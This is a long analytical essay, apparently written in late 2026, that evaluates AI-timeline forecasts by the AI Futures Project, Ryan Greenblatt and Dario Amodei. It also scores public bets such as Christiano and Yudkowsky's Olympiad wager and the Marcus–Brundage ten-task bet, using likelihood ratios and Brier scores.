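The pace multiplier compares real progress with the pace of a fictional scenario, while the authors' median forecasts show what they expected to happen. They have changed their main milestone from the superhuman coder to the automated coder, which is slightly less demanding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (explosion in AI research) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2032 (superhuman coder) |
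| January 2026 | late 2029 (automated coder) | early 2032 (automated coder) | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | 2031 |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | no update |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | no update |

From the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, partly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him that a gap would remain between passing benchmarks and replacing engineers. That August, after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, he moved it to the end of 2029.

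In July 2025 Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. The AI Futures Project attributes this to corrections to the model behind *AI 2027* and to evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. A month earlier, a pseudonymous physicist, titotal, had published a long critique of the model. In one version of it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that 4.05, so infinitely many doublings take only 5/0.1 = 50 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in about four years whether it starts at a minute or a day, and titotal thought there was very little evidence for such a curve.

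The largest delay in the forecasts came from a new model. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

Both men then moved their forecast dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives METR's new tasks and the latest models as the main reasons. Both had thought the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now chose four months and Lifland 4.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

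A plain exponential shows how much these two judgments matter. Start from the 1.5-hour horizon of April 2026 and count a working year as 2,000 hours. Reaching three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old pace. Reaching one year takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new one. The date moves forward by two years, about 18 months of it from the faster doubling and six from the lower requirement. (The group's own dates are earlier because its model lets the doublings speed up.)

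FutureSearch, which contributed to the original timelines forecast, predicted a superhuman coder in 2032, expecting research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. By January 2026 Lifland had moved to the same year, which seemed to support the slower view. Three months later his forecast was a year and a half earlier, while FutureSearch had moved its own by only a year. Nobody can yet say who was closer, because no superhuman coder exists. Friction with the government did occur, but there is little sign that it slowed the models down.

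### Forecasting from uplift

By August, Lifland and colleagues no longer wanted to rely on the time horizon alone. They conceded that nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about how fast the curve should bend. titotal had said something similar a year earlier.

Their favourite replacement uses coding uplift, which is how many times as fast AI makes engineers. They assume that the extra speed, meaning the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The full model lets growth accelerate and gives an earlier date.

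The simple version is easy to check and very sensitive to the first number:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Source of the estimate | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff in April | September 2027 |

A third method extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. That added confidence is only partly justified, because the same people chose the inputs to every method while knowing roughly which answer they expected, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he set his uplift values. The group admits in a footnote that it may have been subconsciously biased.

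Readers of the AI Futures Project update raised other doubts. One thought revenue could keep growing through pilot projects and generous financing even if the models stopped improving. Another asked why a large speed-up for programmers should show that a company could do without them, since a tool that multiplies human work produces nothing without humans. The reply was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so the speed-up is a usable sign of how much is left to automate. That is plausible for most coding tasks, but it assumes that the last few won't be much harder to automate than the rest.

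### Good updating or an unstable method?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November in response to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone brings it to about 1.7 times, which they calculate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. A company with such AI would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the best human ones without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had given it an even chance of happening before 2029.

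Changing a forecast is not a mistake in itself. There was new evidence each time, and the stated uncertainty was always wide. According to figures that a reader copied from the group's website in August, Kokotajlo's uplift method gave an 80% interval for the automated coder from November 2026 to May 2031. That range spans four and a half years, so the median can move by 18 months and stay well within it.

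The direction of a good forecaster's changes should also be hard to predict, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date next month should move now. Lifland's AGI median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have gone in the same direction only about 6% of the time. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that he was updating too slowly. Since then the changes have gone in both directions, which is a better sign.

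The reversals are more worrying where they concern the same assumption. The December 2025 model moved the forecast dates later because it assumed a smaller early speedup in research from AI. Eleven months later, the group moved the dates earlier because AI seemed to be speeding up research after all. In August, Lifland was glad he had forecast the superhuman coder for 2030 instead of December 2028, the old model's date, and he thought 2030 looked more accurate. If his November forecast is correct, the old model's date was closer than his.

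Some of the instability comes from judgment that no model captures. In an AI Futures Project comment thread, Lifland told a reader that, outside the model's inputs, the biggest remaining difference between his dates and Kokotajlo's was at the "vibes level". Kokotajlo feels that coding agents are heading for full automation in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland feels that it will take longer. The months in their published dates therefore carry very little information.

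In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November change but thinks much of it corrects an earlier failure to update. He argues that the companies had been describing their internal pace for months and that nobody should have needed METR to confirm it. He has a point about August, when staff surveys at Anthropic implied that the extra speed from AI was doubling about every 3.5 months, even after an adjustment for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. But the group also had a good reason to discount surveys in which employees estimate their own productivity. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

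Until August, the group had never made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and some members had assumed that nobody would. The forecasts now apply only if development goes as fast as technology allows. That makes them more useful for deciding whether to slow down, but if there were a serious pause in 2027, it would be impossible to tell whether the dates had been right.

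## How accurate have Ryan Greenblatt's and Dario Amodei's forecasts been?

Kokotajlo pushed his dates back in August 2025 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. That autumn Greenblatt published detailed objections to two forecasts by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and gave his own. Greenblatt's and Amodei's records are unusually easy to compare because they disagreed about the same milestones and dates.

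### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made the better-known forecast in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), is dated 11 March. According to the Council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", meaning between June and September 2025. He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months.

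He was answering a question about jobs, and he expected programmers to keep deciding what a program should do and whether its design was secure. He thought AI would make them more productive as long as they still had such work to do. So the fact that companies still employ programmers doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. But he didn't define "the code", which could mean all the code in the world or only the code at companies like his own.

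Amodei's forecast was far off on the broad reading. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but even twice the production figure would have been well short of 90%.

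Amodei defended the narrow reading in an interview with Marc Benioff of Salesforce, saying the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams, though not uniformly. In October 2025, Greenblatt examined the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, relying partly on private conversations with employees. He estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning accepted into code that other employees use or that the company might release. A minority of teams had reached 90%.

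Some later figures are higher. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI had written all his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code above 80% in May 2026.

| Code counted | Date | AI's share | 90% reached? |
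|---|---|---|---|
| Production code everywhere | autumn 2025 | 20–25% | No |
| All code everywhere | autumn 2025 | about 40% | No |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | about 50% | No |
| The same, plus scripts that people run once and discard | October 2025 | nearer 90% than 50% | Arguably |
| Merged code in some Anthropic teams | October 2025 | about 90% | Yes |
| One senior engineer's code | January 2026 | 100% | Yes |
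| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | Not clearly |

The forecast was therefore wrong if it referred to all of a company's merged code, though AI's share was rising quickly. In October, Greenblatt thought Anthropic would reach 90% between 9 and 15 months after Amodei's talk. The May figure comes from 14 months after the talk, so even Greenblatt's range may have been slightly early.

Greenblatt also tried to estimate the size of Amodei's mistake. He read "three to six months" as a median of four and a half, with about a 65% chance of the prediction coming true within six, and estimated that his own forecast would have scored a little over one bit better than Amodei's. A one-bit advantage means having given twice the probability to what happened. Greenblatt cared less about this modest advantage than about Amodei having called the forecast true without clearly correcting himself.

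### Why the share of code says little about productivity

Taylor (2025), in *2025 in AI predictions*, scored Amodei's forecast "False in the relevant sense" because she doesn't consider the number of lines of code a relevant measure. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and an AI adds 900, making the AI's share 90%. If 800 of the AI's lines go into charts and small tools that nobody would have paid an engineer to make, the useful output has perhaps only doubled.

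Greenblatt guessed that AI would make engineers less than twice as productive when it wrote 90% of Anthropic's code. A reader objected that good companies review code before merging it, so a speed-up that small would mean quality had dropped a lot. In his later *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt partly agreed about quality. He wrote that AI-written code was generally sloppier and that often nobody fully understood it. People had also moved towards tasks that suited AI, including lower-value ones. An engineer who estimates how long this week's work would have taken without AI will then greatly overestimate the speed-up, because without AI they would have done different work.

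### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Amodei's more important forecast is also Anthropic's official one. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, able to use a computer in all the ways a person can and to work alone for days or weeks. Amodei also wrote in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that a company could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

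Anthropic's confidence is harder to establish. It wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but in the document it submitted it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave a range of two to four years, ending in March 2029, with "70 or 80 percent" confidence. Around the end of August 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still thought things were "pretty well on track" for systems that somebody could build by the end of 2026, according to *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*.

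In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025, Greenblatt turned this into something testable. Powerful AI, he proposed, should be able to do three things with almost no human help:

- carry out AI research at least as fast as people do
- do the remote research work of any one company in most scientific fields
- do the great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely

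Greenblatt would count Anthropic's forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He interpreted the forecast as a probability of about 50%, while his own estimate was about 6%.

The result could count more heavily against Greenblatt's forecast than against Anthropic's. If powerful AI arrives in time, Anthropic will have given that outcome about eight times the probability that Greenblatt did, 50% against 6%. If it doesn't, Greenblatt will have given that outcome less than twice the probability that Anthropic did, 94% against 50%. Anthropic's Brier score on the question will be 0.25 either way, while Greenblatt's will be 0.88 if powerful AI arrives in time and 0.004 if it doesn't.

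### The signs along the way

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027, and Anthropic had published almost no intermediate forecasts, so he wrote a timeline for the company. He compressed 27 months of events from *AI 2027* into the 17 months between October 2025 and March 2027. Anthropic never endorsed the timeline. It assumes steady progress, so a company counting on a sudden breakthrough could reject it. The tasks in it are ones that the AI company's own engineers would do.

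| Date in the timeline | Sign | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work as if 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long tasks | Roughly met in April, by Greenblatt's estimates |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks | Speed perhaps met by autumn; tasks not shown |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months | Speed uncertain; tasks met only where results are easy to check |
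| October or November 2026 | AI rebuilds a program like the Rust compiler from scratch, and it runs about as fast | Partly met by similar but less polished projects |
| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | Not met |

In early April 2026 Greenblatt estimated the engineers' speed-up at 1.6 times and thought AI matched a typical Anthropic engineer on tasks that took the engineer about five hours. That estimate was for an engineer who already knew the code. The March sign concerned one who didn't, who may have needed close to a full day for the same tasks. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a few days later, Greenblatt raised his speed-up estimate to about 1.75 times.

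Whether the later signs have appeared depends on what you measure. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks, which is far short of usually completing two weeks of work. The September sign also required 90% success on tasks of a few weeks, whereas Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes.

The speed-up looks much closer to the timeline. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough formula for how a speed-up in staff's work, *L*, changes the pace of AI progress:

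pace = ⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If staff work four times as fast, progress is only about 1.75 times as fast, because they still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

According to METR's report on Anthropic, AI alone had brought the company's pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Running the formula backwards from that figure, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast, which falls between the June and September signs. But Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and these give results from just under 3 to about 11. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

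Powerful AI by early 2027 still looks unlikely. Greenblatt put the probability at 6% and said in advance that he would raise it only to about 15% if the June signs appeared on time. They appeared late or not at all. Mother Jones reports that even the people most worried about extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

### Greenblatt expected a slower 2026

Greenblatt has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. At the start of 2025 he took seriously the argument that agents would soon manage eight-hour tasks on METR's test. By August GPT-5 had reached only a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was steady rather than explosive. He expected the length of tasks agents could manage to double about every 170 days for the next two years and to reach two weeks of work around the start of 2028.

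That was too slow. From METR's revised figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5, doubling every 170 days gives about 18 hours by the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the week of work reported from METR's November tests again means 40 hours at 50% success, the doubling time was about 112 days, and the horizon would reach two weeks in late December 2026, a year before Greenblatt's date. (METR changed its tasks twice in between, so the exact number of days deserves little trust.)

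His November 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low. He expected an engineering speed-up of 1.75 times, but by his own estimate that had already arrived in April. He expected AI companies' annualized revenue to be around $100 billion by May 2027, but by September 2026 press estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic alone totaled about $135 billion.

He had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025. Companies had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning for agents, and he thought they had already taken the easy gains. Part of the progress had come from using more computing on each task, which can't continue indefinitely once an agent costs as much as a person. In April 2026 he reversed his forecast and expected decidedly faster progress that year.

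It isn't clear that he was right to reverse his forecast. He had defined speed by something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best public models' scores on it have kept rising at about the same rate as before. Only Anthropic's internal models show a clear acceleration. On public evidence alone, his original forecast was only slightly off.

Judging by Anthropic's internal estimate, he was still too cautious after the reversal. He expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

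Anthropic had been cautious on this question too. In April it attributed the gains in Mythos Preview to human research rather than AI assistance, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*. It also estimated that doubling the overall pace would require AI to help its staff about ten times as much as it then did. Its staff survey had put that help at a factor of four, so the required factor would be something like 40. Greenblatt objected that staff working about 5.3 times as fast would be enough. Seven months later, METR found that the pace had nearly doubled, which fits Greenblatt's estimate much better unless AI's help had grown tenfold by then.

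### An agent that can check its own work

Greenblatt changed his mind most after agents did better than he expected on software tasks that need no new ideas and whose results the agent can check quickly and cheaply. A typical example is writing a program that behaves exactly like an existing one. He had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's set. By early 2026, Redwood Research estimated that it was around 20 times as long, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible.

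He based this partly on his own experiments. He gave agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, with instructions that took him an hour or two to write. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. One result came close to a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code.

He thinks agents do so well here because they can write their own tests. The agent builds a large set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and repeats this until its budget runs out. A wrong decision doesn't ruin the project because a failed test soon exposes it.

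The earlier example of an agent that makes mistakes on 2% of its steps shows how strong the effect can be. Without repairs, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. If tests let it find and repair a share *c* of those mistakes, the length of task it can finish half the time grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − *c*):

| Mistakes repaired | Steps at 50% success | Increase |
|---|---|---|
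| None | 34 | |
| 75% | 138 | 4 times |
| 95% | 693 | 20 times |
| 99% | 3,466 | 100 times |

In this example, the gap Greenblatt expected corresponds to repairing 75% of all mistakes, and the gap he found corresponds to repairing 95%. Each further doubling also takes a smaller improvement than the last, so the horizon can rise sharply while the underlying model gets only slightly better. Greenblatt believes this has already begun on easily checked tasks. He admits he had missed that such tasks help AI in two ways, since companies can also train models on them more easily.

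The effect weakens quickly on other tasks. The tests have to be good, and an agent that misunderstands the goal may write tests with the same misunderstanding. Some software, such as systems that run on many computers at once, is hard to build by small corrections. Most AI research needs either expensive experiments or judgment about which ideas to try, and Greenblatt found agents' judgment poor and slow to improve. When he asked agents to improve something experts had already tuned well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. He thought their time horizon was two or three times shorter on ordinary tasks inside AI companies than on METR's set.

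Even so, he raised his probability that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Part of the increase comes from a change of definition. The new figure is for the point at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, where losing the researchers would slow progress by only about 5%, he gives about 26%. His estimate was 25% at the beginning of 2025, fell after GPT-5, and returned to about the same level eight months later.

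### Errors in opposite directions

Amodei's dated forecasts have been too early. AI took at least three times as long as the midpoint of his forecast range to write close to 90% of Anthropic's merged code. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that models would earn billions and help write code within five years. If they did, that forecast was excellent, but he cited no written version that anyone could score.

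Since August 2025 Greenblatt has mostly erred the other way, expecting progress to be slower than it was. In November he forecast a speed-up within 14 months that arrived in about five, so he was wrong by nearly as large a factor as Amodei. He also judged that outcome himself, and measuring how much AI helps engineers is much harder than counting lines of code. Among the questions whose deadlines have passed, the two disagreed most directly about the share of code written by AI, and Greenblatt was closer.

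He may now have overcorrected. In April he predicted that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% chance of completing easily checked software tasks that take a person years or even decades, but would reach 90% reliability only on tasks that take hours or days.

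## What have public bets between disagreeing researchers shown?

Before comparing his forecasts with Amodei's, Greenblatt had to guess how probable Amodei considered the outcomes. People who bet against each other avoid this guesswork by choosing in advance an outcome that one of them thinks is more likely than the other does, so the result tests their disagreement.

### A quarrel about jumps

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how abruptly AI will overtake people. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, Christiano expects continuous progress, while Yudkowsky expects a sudden transition around human level. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, who thought the AI revolution would be as gradual as the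 Industrial Revolution. Gradual progress would let people learn from the failures of slightly weaker systems, which they may not be able to do if the transition is sudden.

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding an event that would separate their views. Yudkowsky named several that seemed likelier if Christiano was right than if he himself was, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, in which case the winnings would be of little use.

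Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems and 42 points. Christiano first gave AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025. Then he looked through past exams, noticed that four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and raised his figure to 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

Christiano wrote down the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI had to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, under the contest's time limits, and it had to be built before the Olympiad it competed in. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that. The winner would get no money, only what Christiano called "epistemic credit".

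### The gold medals of July 2025

Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Olympiad coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students'. In 2024 the company's systems scored 28 points, but they needed two to three days of computing, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language. The 2025 model worked in ordinary language and within the time limit.

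OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, but unlike Google's, its score was not official. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI had three former medallists grade the proofs instead of the Olympiad's coordinators.

Nobody outside the companies checked how either model had produced its answers. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes the Olympiad's president as saying that the organization "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing the companies used or whether people helped. She adds that such models often write several solutions and submit the best one, which students can't do. These are good reasons not to rank the models against the students, but they give little reason to doubt that an AI could now reach a gold-medal score.

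Settling the forecast still took months. The play-money Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* depended on Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledging the result. Traders had argued about whether a newer model could qualify by solving the problems from an older contest, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025". Christiano replied that he would judge only by a system built before the 2025 contest. The market closed on 9 December, and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

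### How much is one correct forecast worth?

The usual way to compare two forecasts is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one person gave to what happened divided by the probability the other gave:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who trusted both men equally as forecasters before the result should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, or 67% to 33%. Someone who trusted Christiano four times as much should still trust him twice as much. A factor of two is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit.

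This is modest evidence, because even if 8% had been the right probability, gold would have happened about one time in twelve. Yudkowsky would need to win four independent bets on these terms to bring the ratio to 16. And as Christiano warned at the time, neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to change our opinion of them by less than the formula suggests.

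Yudkowsky, the winner, also thought that gold was unlikely. His Brier score on this one question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both much worse than the score for a 50% forecast. One reader of the terms gave 30%, and another thought most people in deep learning would go higher than 16%. Those readers may have been better informed than either man. The public was even more cautious, with a July 2021 forecast putting the median date for gold at 2043.

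### Did the result test jumps at all?

Christiano said before the event that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. He thought gold would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on steadily making models larger.

But he also explained that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in general. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in it because it had little economic value. His argument for continuity applied mainly to crowded, valuable fields, where many competitors have already tried the easy improvements, so a surprise in a neglected field doesn't contradict it.

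AI's progress to gold looks fairly gradual. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that the models solved were rated 25 or less, and in May Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US Olympiad. The sixth problem was rated 50, and no AI system found even the right answer. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, and only one other year since 2000 had as many easy and medium ones as 2025. On a more typical paper, the same models might well have missed gold.

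The result was arguably a jump. A year earlier Google had needed specialised systems, while OpenAI said its new model was general and that the result surprised many of its own researchers. Gary Marcus objected that nobody had yet seen direct evidence that the model was general. OpenAI published few details, so outsiders could not tell whether the result came from a new method or from a large amount of computing. Epoch AI saw the main advance as reliability, because the models wrote five proofs without a logical gap and had only one submission for each.

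The gold medal is therefore decent evidence that AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano had expected, but very weak evidence that AI progresses in jumps. An AI can win gold early through fast, steady progress or through a sudden jump. A bet on the largest gain in score between two Olympiads would have distinguished better between these two paths. Christiano's more confident forecast, about the hardest problem, came true for 2025, although several systems got full marks a year later.

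### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus made a more ambitious bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, they list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

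Neither man appears to have published a scorecard for 2026, and the judges don't rule until after the deadline. The table's last column is therefore a provisional reading as of late November 2026. "Open" marks tasks without a clear result.

| Task | Level | Provisional status |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Ordinary adult | Open |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Perhaps met by the end of 2025 |
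| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve its puzzles | Ordinary adult | Partly: Pokémon, but not the harder levels of Slay the Spire 2 |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Open |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Not shown; Greenblatt's large projects had bugs |
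| Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction | Best humans | Open |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | Best humans | Open |
| Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries | Best humans | No clear case, though agents have settled open mathematical questions |
| Turn published proofs into a form that software can check | Best humans | Plausible, but the terms require 20 out of 20 |

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the tasks. Three of them require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so AI must do at least one of those three even if it does everything else. A reader of the bet pointed out that these tasks go well beyond what most people mean by AGI, and that the terms probably favored Marcus.

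The odds imply that Brundage was very confident. Risking $20,000 to win $2,000 makes sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, each would need about an 89% chance. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* had 54 forecasters in January 2025, who gave Brundage just 17%. (Both men promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens, so the bet decides only who chooses the charity. That makes it cheaper to be overconfident.)

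We don't know what probability Marcus assigned. To take the bet, he only had to think that Brundage's chance of winning was below 91%, and both men ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. If Marcus wins, we will learn that Brundage was overconfident, but not how good Marcus's forecast was.

The terms set generous limits on cost. The judges may count a task as possible even if nobody has tried it, provided it would take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges also have broad discretion, which they will need because the quality standards are vague. Critics disagree about which human novels deserve a Pulitzer, and most human programmers wouldn't meet a "bug-free" standard.

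### Grading Marcus by the same rule

Marcus has made other dated forecasts, and so has Brundage. The verdicts for 2025 come mainly from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | No single system will do more than four of the ten tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Marcus | AI will not be smarter than any single human, as Elon Musk had predicted | End of 2025 | Correct, though AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge |
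| Marcus | Humanoid robots for the home will be "all demo and very little product" | 2026 | Open, with no threshold |
| Brundage | AI capable of causing a very serious incident will arrive | 2025 | Likely false |
| Brundage | Something clearly superhuman in most respects will exist | End of 2027 | Open |

Marcus was right on both questions that have closed, but neither was difficult. Since forecasters gave only a 17% chance of eight tasks in three years, few people can have expected five in the first year. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus answered an extreme claim by Musk, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), he and Vivek Wadhwa had offered Musk a smaller bet on AGI. These public offers show that Marcus was willing to commit himself, but they give only one side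 of a disagreement.

All of Marcus's forecasts in the table say that something won't happen, and forecasts like that usually come true. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that sceptics repeat the same denial until shortly before the event. Suppose a milestone arrives in the tenth year, and a sceptic says at the start of every year that it won't come within two. The sceptic is right eight times out of ten, but wrong in the two years when a warning would have been useful. A fair test of Marcus would include events he thinks will probably happen, or probabilities so low that he would be heavily penalised for being wrong.

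The verdict on Brundage's forecast is less certain than it looks, because he predicted a capability, and the lack of a disaster doesn't show that the capability was absent. His forecast is as hard to score as Marcus's remark about robots.

### What makes a bet informative

A large gap in probabilities matters more than the size of the stake. The table shows how strongly each result favours the person whose forecast was closer:

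| Forecasts | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 16% (Christiano and Yudkowsky) | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 40% and 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6% and 50% (Greenblatt and Anthropic, as he reads it) | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 17% and 91% (Metaculus and Brundage) | 5.4 | 9.2 |

We will therefore learn much more about Brundage's judgment from the ten-task bet than we learned about Yudkowsky's from the Olympiad, as long as people accept the ruling. The Olympiad result was easier to settle because the contest has its own graders and a points threshold, though even there Yudkowsky and his opponent had used different deadlines. A panel that has to decide whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar will find it harder to convince the loser.

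Relevance is the hardest condition to meet. The ten tasks bear directly on what Marcus and Brundage disagree about, which is how soon AI will match people across many kinds of work. A bet on whether the best score on the Epoch index will rise ten points within three months, nearly three times its usual pace, would be a closer test of the dispute about jumps. But Yudkowsky expects the break around human level, so years of smooth progress before then wouldn't count strongly against him. He and Christiano also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

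## Does a good record show whom to believe next?

People look up a forecaster's record mostly to decide how much to trust the next forecast. Records are useful for this in weather forecasting, because the forecaster makes the same kind of forecast every day and learns the result the next morning. AI forecasters have made far fewer forecasts that anyone can score, the questions keep changing, and readers care most about events that are still years away.

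### Who gets onto the list

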